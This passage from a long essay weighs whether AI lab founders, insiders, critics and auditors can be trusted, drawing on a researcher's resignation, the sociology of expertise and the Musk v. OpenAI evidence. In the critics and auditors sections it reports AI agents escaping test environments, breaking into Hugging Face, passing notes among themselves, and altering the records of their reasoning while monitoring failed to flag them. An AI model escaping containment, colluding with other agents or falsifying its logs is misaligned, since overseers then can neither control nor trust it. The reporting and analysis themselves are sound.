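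The theory also weakens the case for some critics. The farmers were a small group of specialists, and Collins and Evans did not think that the public at large shared their expertise. Nor did they think that scientists had special authority outside their own specialisms. On this view, a famous physicist's opinion about AI counts as a citizen's opinion. Hinton and Bengio are much closer to the subject, but having helped to invent the methods behind today's AI is not the same as having examined OpenAI's newest model. Collins and Evans use the term *referred expertise* for experience in one field that helps a person to judge another, which is roughly what a veteran of older AI research brings to frontier models.

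Collins and Evans also describe how people with almost no technical knowledge can judge whether a claim is consistent, whether its author has been unreliable before, and whether it is suspiciously self-serving. The Cumbrian farmers had dealt with the nuclear plant's operators for years and had learned to doubt their statements more than a stranger would. The public can judge AI companies in the same way. But suspicion can go too far, and Collins and Evans later explained that they meant their theory to counter unrestrained distrust of experts as well as excessive reliance on science.

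Finally, they distinguished between the rights that come from expertise and the rights people have because a decision affects them. Detecting whether a model can help with a biological attack mainly requires expertise. Deciding how much of that danger is acceptable involves both kinds of right, so citizens who cannot read code still have a right to a say in it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He said both were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and "gambling with our lives".

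*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

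Coxon had less to gain than most people who leave a lab. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six to receive his shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest, though he had criticised both companies. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His resignation is therefore good evidence of how one insider saw the incentives, but it is not evidence that Anthropic had already broken its own rules.

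Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making an AI's goals match what people want. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he replied that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

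Anthropic had largely escaped this kind of criticism before, and most of it had been aimed at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Within days, Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). The post concludes that the dispute was never about the facts.

That conclusion is a problem for the simplest argument from conflict of interest. Hubinger and Marks worked for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and they said publicly that its main product line might lead to human extinction. Some sceptics regard such warnings as advertising, but if the two men meant what they wrote, their jobs had not stopped them from seeing the danger or talking about it. A conflict of interest could still have influenced what they did next. Coxon and Hubinger had much the same information and roughly the same fears, but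 Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Perhaps Hubinger stayed because he can do more good inside, as the builders' case would suggest, or perhaps having a good job there made that easier for him to believe. An outsider can't tell which, and Hubinger may not be certain himself.

The public also had no way to check his figure. Axios' editors called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", though they thought it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. A personal estimate of 10% shows how worried a well-informed person is, but a legislator can't use it to decide which model to restrict.

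Newport answered Hubinger and Marks with a different account of the danger. He thought they were really worried about one kind of agent, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step and carries it out. Most such agents are harmless coding tools. The dangerous ones, he argued, have hacking tools, a model with its guardrails removed, few limits on what they may do, and days to run without supervision. He thought the labs should stop building these, and blamed their enthusiasm on a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology.

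His account is specific, and a regulator could act on it more easily than on a forecast of extinction. But he wrote that the Anthropic staff had "declared that they have no interest in stopping", although neither of the statements he quoted contains such a declaration. He also had to guess what Hubinger meant. To show that ordinary coding agents were safe, he relied on OpenAI's check of tens of millions of records from its own systems.

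### The certainty trough

The Anthropic researchers' doubts resemble a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found among people who worked with nuclear missiles. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that people's trust in a technology does not simply increase with their closeness to it. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of his research, the generals who relied on the missiles were surer that the missiles would hit their targets than the engineers most directly involved in developing them were.

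People who disliked the missiles doubted them, as the makers did. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post, gives the example of Barry Goldwater, a 1964 presidential candidate who attacked the missiles' supposed accuracy and wanted the United States to spend more on bombers. The certainty trough is the dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology. Uncertainty starts high among the makers, falls among committed users, and rises again among opponents.

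Collins and Evans offer two reasons why distance can make people more certain. Scientists at the centre of a dispute keep hearing their colleagues' objections, while everyone else learns about it from simplified accounts. Users also have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system, and small uncertainties don't help them. Once they have decided, they find it harder to keep doubting.

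In AI, the committed users would include investors, companies that have reorganised themselves around a model, and governments that expect AI to make them powerful. MacKenzie's pattern suggests that Hubinger would be a better source on how reliable a safety method is than a minister who has just bought the product. That partly supports the builders, but it also supports former employees, who have worked among them and are freer than current staff to repeat what they heard.

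Founders are harder to classify because they both make AI and have to sell it. If Marks is right that senior staff worry more, founders have not become complacent about AI in general. But a founder can fear AI and still be too confident in his own lab's precautions, and a founder who argues that his lab should lead the race needs to be right about those precautions.

The trough is little help in deciding which opponents to believe. The reading group objected that the bottom of the graph mixes several things, since a person's view of missiles also depended on which military service he belonged to or whether he was running for president. Goldwater's doubts and an engineer's would sit at the same height on the graph, though they rested on different evidence. The makers can also be wrong, because they may know every weakness of their method and still overlook a danger that none of them has studied.

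### What critics lack

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, adds that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. No professor could have discovered that from the public version of ChatGPT. Hugging Face did notice the attack, but only after it had begun.

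Even if outside critics had access to a lab's private model, only the lab could repair it, and the critics might not be able to check that it had done so.

Critics also disagree about what the danger is. Schneier and Sanders described the 2023 debate as a fight between several factions, including "doomsayers" who feared extinction, "reformers" who fought present injustices, and "warriors" who worried about China. They sided mostly with the reformers. Lazar and colleagues argued that if industry leaders believed their next models might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. They thought most signatories believed the danger was some way off, and they argued that the world should give more weight to urgent harms. In 2026 Hubinger's estimate covered only the next ten years, so at least one person building AI no longer thinks the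 danger is far off.

The critics disagree among themselves, as the builders do, so it is difficult to follow them as a group. A government that listened to Gebru might write rules about discrimination, while Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Still, critics sometimes make similar complaints. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, and Coxon expects superhuman systems soon, but both object to the way the labs are racing ahead.

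### Critics' own interests

Critics have a stake in being right, and sometimes a financial one. They could repeat a test until it fails, just as the impatient team repeated it until it passed. Suppose the test wrongly fails a safe model 10% of the time, and a campaigner who wants a fail runs it up to three times. The chance of at least one false alarm rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, even though a campaigner who then publishes only the failed run hasn't lied.

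Both sides of the argument receive money. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from X that attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine became more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that the AI industry supports, such as Leading the Future. Others had no known connection to the industry, and some belonged to people on the left who think fears about AI are hype.

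Johnston sympathises with the safety groups, but he acknowledges that many of them are also well funded and deserve scepticism. He searched only for attacks on them, so his figures can't show which side is better organised. Some of the funding for the warnings also comes from the labs' success. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, spends his gains from AI on AI safety.

Nearly everyone who could judge AI has a conflict of interest, but the size of the interest matters. A campaigner may gain a grant or a larger audience from frightening people, whereas a lab's president may own shares worth billions of dollars. It also matters whether other people can check the claim. Readers can take much less on trust from a critic who publishes the test, including the runs that found nothing, than from a lab that reports only its conclusion.

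### Whether auditors can supply what is missing

A third-party audit is meant to combine a lab's access with a critic's independence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

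Illinois is the first US state to require large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The usefulness of these audits will depend on what the auditors can see. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that labs often run their strongest models internally before much safety testing and without the usual safeguards. He thought labs' published tests might not reflect how they use the models. Gioino reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models without some of their normal protections during the tests that led to break-ins. An auditor who examined only the finished product would have missed those conditions.

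| What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Harmful help that ordinary users can obtain | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| The model without safeguards, before release | What the model can do at its worst | How staff use it inside the lab |
| Internal models, set up as staff run them | Dangers in the lab's own work | Past incidents |
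| Records of what agents did and which alarms went off | Misbehaviour that the lab overlooked | Records that an agent has altered |

The last entry in the table is a real concern. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had tried to hide what they had done and change the written record of their reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag their actions, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators later used to read the records "super, super unreliable". Auditors would therefore need copies of the records that the agents can't reach, and enough skilled people to read some of them without relying on AI. They would also need to interview staff in private and see a model early enough for a bad result to delay its use.

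In Collins and Evans's terms, an auditor needs at least interactional expertise to understand what the lab's engineers say, and contributory expertise in testing to find what they have overlooked. Most people with both have probably worked at a lab or hope to, which brings back some of the conflict of interest. An auditor whom the lab chooses and pays also has a reason to keep the lab happy. A regulator could choose the auditor instead and charge the lab, but that would not protect the auditor from political pressure. Johnston found that METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do, was a target of the campaign that followed Coxon's resignation.

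Audits can address the complaint that critics lack access, and they let someone other than the lab check that a repair has worked. But they are no substitute for public consent, and auditors still have to know which dangers to look for, which critics disagree about. An auditor can also find a serious fault and have no power to stop the lab from using the model. Until the Illinois requirement begins in 2028, audits at the largest American labs will depend mainly on voluntary promises, and a lab can probably replace an auditor whose questions it dislikes.

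## The view that the founders were sincere but naive

AI labs have made voluntary promises about safety since at least 2014, and several have failed. The most charitable explanation is that the founders believed their promises but misjudged how they, their backers and their rivals would behave once AI was worth a great deal of money.

Anyone who holds this view has to show that the founders were sincere and that they made mistakes they should have avoided. Sincerity is easier to show, at least for some founders.

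### What Dario Amodei believed before he had a company

A warning about AI is hard to interpret when it comes from someone who sells AI, so the most useful evidence dates from before the founders had anything to sell. On 27 October 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined a long argument about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit trying to work out how to build a superhuman AI that would not destroy humanity. The other participants were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI research fellow and one of the earliest people to warn about such an AI; Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell.

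Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a 62-page edited transcript of that day. The group discussed an AI whose programmers want it to make people happy, and which does so by making them smile. Yudkowsky feared that a powerful enough version would ignore people and cover everything in smiley faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible. They argued that the AI would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, and thought it odd that anyone would give such a sophisticated system such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but the programmers would have misunderstood the AI, because they knew only that it had behaved well so far.

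Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites this conversation as evidence that the leaders of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. That goes too far, since Amodei spent much of the day arguing that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. But Amodei took an interest in the danger when he had no financial reason to, which rules out the idea that he invented it to sell AI.

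By July 2017 Amodei was a safety researcher at OpenAI, which had about 55 staff. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity. He also thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that it would become clear how to make AGI safe as it came closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue. He had "no interest in getting rich from AGI", partly because he thought money would mean something quite different afterwards.

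An employee of an AI lab has some reason to talk up its safety work, so this is weaker evidence than the 2013 conversation. Still, someone making up a danger to impress donors would probably have chosen a more plausible one. Amodei's warnings became more alarming later, as AI improved and he had a company to run. The early record shows that his fear came before the company, but it doesn't rule out other influences since then on how he expresses it.

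Many people with no company to promote share the fear. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

This evidence doesn't cover every founder. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that OpenAI could avert a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of labs, which would eventually work with an international body like NATO. He recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to other questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Hedley's memory is weaker evidence of what Brockman wanted than OpenAI's early emails and Brockman's own diary. But it suggests that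 the leaders of a single lab could differ widely in how much they worried, so some founders may have been sincere and others not.

### What they expected, and when

OpenAI's founders expected in 2015 that a non-profit could reach the frontier on donations. Two years later, Wiblin asked Amodei whether OpenAI might sell services to pay for more computing power. Amodei answered that he was no expert, but was not sure a non-profit could sell things. In fact non-profits can, and many universities and museums do. He also explained that the big industrial labs had been winning the competition for talent, partly because they had more compute. So he knew what it took to stay competitive, but does not seem to have thought much about how OpenAI would keep paying for it. Others at OpenAI were responsible for that, and they set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

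The belief that people would cooperate goes back at least to 2013, when Karnofsky told the group that once people recognised a technology as dangerous, he would expect them to take it seriously and work together. Amodei supported him with examples. NASA took asteroid risk seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, because of safety concerns. In MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreement, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it "relatively easy" to get people to rally behind safety, and Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

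The asteroid was a poor comparison because no country gets rich by letting an asteroid hit the Earth, whereas a company can get very rich by building AI before its rivals do. Synthetic biology was a better comparison because it has commercial uses, but DARPA could refuse to fund it without losing customers.

By 2017 Amodei was more cautious. He knew about the danger of an arms race and was trying to prevent one, partly through friendship. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while and had just published a paper with Shane Legg and others there. He told Wiblin that when people at the main labs are friends, there is less fear and uncertainty, and they can settle their disagreements. He wondered whether this would still work when many more organisations joined in. He said, "My hope is that we can," and then, "No, it's not an easy thing." Alexander's quotation stops before the second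 remark, which makes Amodei sound more hopeful than he was.

Events in 2022 were a fair test of this theory, because Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and knew people there well. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Anthropic did have a model, but was holding it back. Former colleagues apparently could not find out, or could not trust, each other's plans. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis told Axios (2025) that a race makes AI harder to keep safe, and that there seemed to be less cooperation in the world. Britain and the United States had just refused to sign a statement on AI safety at a summit in Paris.

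Amodei also expected ordinary good sense to help keep AI safe. In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined that Google was breeding programs that sometimes escaped from their sandbox, a sealed environment for containing them. Amodei doubted that Google would do this, because its engineers would know it was a bad idea, if only on design grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since had models break out of their test environments, despite employing many excellent engineers. These models are not the kind of program Yudkowsky had in mind, however.

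His most consequential mistake may have been about his own influence. He told Wiblin that his safety research might speed up AI a little, "although that's probably a minor effect", and that he had little control over how fast the field moved. Part of that research was a way to teach an AI a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A person compares two short clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one, and another program learns from many such choices to predict what the person wants. The AI then practises against those predictions and produces new clips to compare. Amodei and his co-authors used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip with about half an hour of a person's feedback. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Making AI do what people want also makes it something they will pay for, though this was perhaps less obvious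 at the time of the backflip experiment.

### DeepMind's bargain with Google

DeepMind's founders had tried to protect their company's purpose before OpenAI existed. When they sold it in January 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. Mustafa Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, according to *Book review*.

The public learned of the board from a leak. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed and cited it as one way the company was trying to lead on ethics. But three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind still would not say who was on the board, what it discussed, or whether it had ever formally met. The newspaper had asked several times and received one answer on the record. A secret board can do useful work, but if Google had ignored this one, nobody outside would have known to complain.

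DeepMind's managers also spent years trying to get more independence from Google. They wanted an independent legal structure for their sensitive research, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which quotes a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report. Google called off the talks. According to Fudzilla (2021), Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, was on that board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join.

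Seven years after the founders asked for a board to guard against misuse of their work, Google's own executives were to do most of the reviewing. Hassabis had also reportedly sold the company on the condition that Google would keep its AI out of certain military uses. Axios reported that in spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose".

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before they sold the company to Google in 2014, so that was the time to demand legal independence if they wanted it. Perhaps they did demand it, and Google refused. After the sale, they had little to bargain with except the chance that they and their researchers might leave. Without the full contract, an outsider cannot tell whether Google broke its terms or the founders accepted terms too vague to break, but in either case they trusted Google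 more than they should have.

### How sincere people drift

Bad forecasts can explain why founders came under pressure, but not why well-meaning people gave in to it while still thinking of themselves as careful. Part of the answer is what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want and sincerely believe the evidence led them to it.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues showed how easily taking a side can bias people's judgment. They gave pairs of students the same file about a lawsuit over a motor accident, with one student playing the injured person and the other the defendant. The students had to guess what a judge would award, with a bonus for an accurate guess, and then try to agree on a settlement. When they knew their roles before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed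 to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. A founder also knows his side before he reads any test result, and he may have been on it for ten years, whereas the students held their roles for less than an afternoon and had only a few dollars at stake.

Amodei told Wiblin that he distrusted research without regular feedback from experiments, because "it's really easy for people to fool themselves". He was talking about mathematical work on AI safety, but a decision to race gets even less feedback, because nobody can run the year again without the race and compare the results.

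Motivated reasoning is hardest to notice in small decisions. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Rubber seals were supposed to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets. After some earlier flights, engineers found that the gas had eaten into the seals. The design allowed for no such damage, but the shuttle had come home safely, so they studied the problem, decided there was still a margin of safety, and flew again. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design.

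Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people in an organisation gradually come to treat as normal something their own standards once forbade. She found managers who had mostly followed NASA's procedures, with a technical argument for each step, rather than managers who were knowingly gambling with astronauts' lives.

A run of successes made those arguments look better than they were. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) that the first 24 were all safe, so NASA could not infer much from its clean record about whether the risk was that high. An AI lab can learn even less from its record, because its next model is more capable than those it has already released. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013, arguing that an AI may behave well 10,000 times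 in simulation, but its first attempt in the real world is a different kind of trial.

DeepMind's history fits the pattern reasonably well. Board members can speak freely when their names are not published. Google's executives know Google's products, so it makes some sense for them to review new ones. A company that already sells software to governments may see little difference in selling them AI. Someone who compared each arrangement only with the one before it might never have noticed how far the company had moved.

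People who do notice often leave. Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team in 2017 consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. Amodei told Wiblin that he wanted to stay until AGI arrived. Both men had left by the end of 2021, Amodei to help found Anthropic and Christiano to start a non-profit for safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

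Departures can change a lab even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose 30 of its 100 staff would object to a rushed release. If a fifth of the objectors resign each year, and the lab replaces them with people who would not object, only about ten are left after five years. The remaining staff then hear fewer objections and find it easier to believe that no serious ones exist. The process does not always go that far. Anthropic still employs people who say publicly that AI may kill everyone, and Samuel Marks, a safety lead there, says its senior staff tend to be more worried than the rest.

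### Whether "naive" is the right word

Defenders of the founders can point out that they foresaw the pressures they would face quite early and took precautions, which naive people don't usually do. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board because they expected a large company to face temptation. OpenAI's founders made it a non-profit so that no investor could demand a return. OpenAI later promised in its Charter to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI first.

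That is a good answer to the claim that the founders never thought about money, but not to the narrower charge that they put too much faith in their precautions. They understood the problem but did not do much about it, because most of their precautions depended on the goodwill of the people they had to restrain. Google could decide who reviewed DeepMind's work, and OpenAI later dropped the promise it had written in its Charter.

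Harsher critics think that "naive" lets the founders off too lightly. The law often distinguishes a careless driver, who fails to notice a danger, from a reckless one, who notices it and drives on. Amodei heard Yudkowsky's doubts about cooperation in person. The same year, Armstrong and colleagues at Oxford published their model of teams that cut corners on safety to win. Each new lab has had less excuse than the one before. By 2021 anyone starting a lab could also study what had happened at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI from the inside.

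It is hard to see how an intelligent founder in 2021 could have been naive about competition itself. But recklessness means taking a risk without a good enough reason, and Anthropic's founders thought they had one. Whether they were reckless depends largely on whether they were right that powerful AI was coming anyway, in which case joining the race may have been dangerous but defensible.

Founders may also have had good reasons to abandon their early plans. OpenAI's leaders learned that frontier models would cost far more than donors were giving, and they would probably have fallen behind if they had relied on donations alone. Amodei had changed his mind about important things before he had a company to protect. He used to argue that AGI should come soon, while the world was fairly peaceful, but by 2017 a year of political instability had made him doubt that argument.

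Nobody should object to founders changing their policies when the facts change, but critics can fairly ask which way the changes go. If new facts favoured caution as often as speed, a founder who revised his policy eight times would have only a one in 256 chance of loosening it every time. The real facts may not be so evenly balanced, since scaling did work and compute was expensive. Some changes have also been towards caution. In 2026 Amodei came to support binding regulation and then a slowdown. Anthropic also insisted on limits to the Pentagon's use of its AI, including for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company and that rivals accepted the terms it had rejected. That is decent evidence that Anthropic meant those limits, though losing one customer would hurt it less than losing its place in the race.

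### Telling naivety from a reasonable mistake

A mistake is reasonable if a careful person with the same information and nothing to gain would probably have made it too. The best evidence is therefore what such people predicted at the time. The 2013 transcript is useful because it records five people's opinions from before there was much money in the subject.

Yudkowsky was the better judge of how engineers would behave. He argued that they put performance first, and that if a system is too hard to understand, they give up trying and use it anyway. That fairly describes what the labs later did with language models. But he also thought that neural networks, the technology behind every current model, had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Amodei and Steinhardt found it fairly plausible that somebody would build a system that simply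 answered questions in ordinary English, and ChatGPT came out nine years later. Yudkowsky thought such a system would be very hard to build, and guessed that a version without goals of its own would take 50 years longer than a safe superhuman AI.

So Amodei's views on the technology and Yudkowsky's views on the people both turned out to be mostly right. Nobody listening that day could have known this, and a young scientist who noticed that Yudkowsky was out of date on neural networks had some reason to discount his other opinions. Quoting only the warnings that came true makes the founders look more foolish than they were.

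OpenAI's reliance on donations looks like a reasonable mistake in 2015, when few people expected frontier models to need billions of dollars. The hope for cooperation is harder to excuse by the end of 2017. If Hedley's account is right, Amodei and his adviser could not even interest Brockman in the idea, let alone another lab. DeepMind's trust in its buyer seems the most avoidable mistake, because it did not depend on any forecast about AI. Companies had been buying and reorganising other companies for a century, and a good lawyer could have explained what an advisory board cannot do.

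Records from the time could change these verdicts. If DeepMind's lawyers asked for enforceable independence and Google refused, the founders knowingly accepted a risk. If somebody at OpenAI carefully estimated the cost of the next five years and concluded that donations would cover it, the estimate was wrong, but the founders had examined the question. If nobody raised these questions, "naive" is the better word. A founder who praised a safeguard in public while telling friends it would never hold was not naive.

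## The view that the founders deceived the public

Critics often accuse the labs of both false promises and insincere warnings, but these two kinds of strategic deception need different evidence. To show that OpenAI's promises were false, a critic has to know what its founders intended when they made them. To show that warnings of catastrophe are advertising, a critic needs evidence that the people giving them are not really afraid. A founder could be guilty of only one. He might be terrified of AI and, for that reason, mislead donors about the company he was building to control it.

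The best evidence about the founders' promises comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk alleged that OpenAI had broken its commitment to remain a non-profit. He wanted $150 billion paid into a charitable trust and the for-profit company unwound (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The case made public the founders' private emails, call notes and one founder's diary.

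### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a message from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI's launch. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. So Altman did not invent the builders' main argument later for the public. But Musk was very rich and known to fear AI, so the private email may also have been a sales pitch to a possible donor.

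The emails on openness are more awkward for OpenAI. OpenAI said at launch that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Less than a month later, in January 2016, Ilya Sutskever told Musk and the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

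Musk later complained in court that OpenAI had become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name. OpenAI published the exchange to show that he had agreed to the change in advance, and it does make his surprise hard to believe. But the researchers who joined because of the promise did not see that email. Attracting staff with an openness policy while expecting to drop it comes close to the definition of strategic deception. On a milder reading, Sutskever thought openness was right while AI was weak, and the announcement never promised that it would last.

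Musk's emails also show that he thought OpenAI was raising too little money. In one, which Fortune (2024) reported, he wrote that it "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". By OpenAI's count, he gave less than $45 million while it was a non-profit, and other donors gave more than $90 million.

The two sides disagree most sharply about a call in September 2017. Musk's lawyers told the court he had insisted that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the notes, in which Musk asked how to move from a non-profit to something essentially philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". (The founders used "B-corp" for a public benefit corporation, and a C-corp is an ordinary company.) He wanted the non-profit to survive "in some form", and said they must not lose the "moral high ground". OpenAI also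 published the registration of a public benefit corporation that Musk created on 15 September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new structure.

Musk's lawyers therefore left out the part of his sentence that hurt his case. OpenAI says the talks failed because Musk wanted a majority of the shares and full control, and that he said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk told the jury that he left because his co-founders had decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. On either account, the founders were discussing a company with shareholders less than two years after they told the public that OpenAI would be free of the need to make money.

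### Greg Brockman's diary

After the talks collapsed, Musk's representative Shivon Zilis said that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit. They would have to give him two more board seats and promise not to quit for a while. Brockman considered these terms in his diary on 6 November 2017.

Musk's lawyers quoted several passages from that day and presented them as a confession. Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him", since they still wanted a for-profit, only without him. He also wrote that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

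OpenAI reads the same passages as evidence that Brockman was trying not to lie. It argues that he and Sutskever refused Musk's terms because accepting them and then starting a for-profit would have been deceitful. Sutskever told the others that day that he could be happy in a non-profit, and the founders' list of options included a non-profit "w/ lots of funding". Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit (Xu, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

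The context clearly helps OpenAI with the remark about lying, but less with the word "correctly", which was Brockman's own. He was imagining a for-profit without Musk, and OpenAI set one up in 2019. OpenAI answers that Musk knew by then what was coming. In January 2018 he had agreed that OpenAI should try to raise $10 billion by selling a digital currency, which would have required a for-profit subsidiary. When he quit the next month, he told the others that he supported their search for billions of dollars but did not think they would succeed.

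In a diary entry from August 2017, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters reports that he told the court a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He invested no money to get his stake of nearly $30 billion. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman conceded that he had not. He pointed out that the non-profit's own stake was worth as much as $200 billion, which made it one of the best-resourced charities in the world.

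The line about a billion dollars is better evidence of Brockman's motives than anything he said in an interview, because he wrote it for himself. It shows that he wanted to be rich while helping to run a charity, but he may also have cared about the charity's purpose, since people often want both. The published passages are mostly about Musk, money and control because two sets of lawyers chose them for a case about those things.

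### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims. The first question on their form was whether he had sued too late. They found that he had, and never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. Goldman quotes her as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the verdict.

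OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the result "substantive" and said it confirmed that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Molo said Musk would appeal, and replied that there had been "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) confirms that there was no such finding.

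The verdict suggests that the jurors thought OpenAI's move toward profit had been visible for years. Musk had three years to bring his main claim, and he argued that the time began in 2023, when an investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. OpenAI argued that he had known enough long before then, because it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. The jurors sided with OpenAI. But even a visible change can break a promise, and no one has proved whether the founders meant theirs in 2015.

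### Sam Altman and the board

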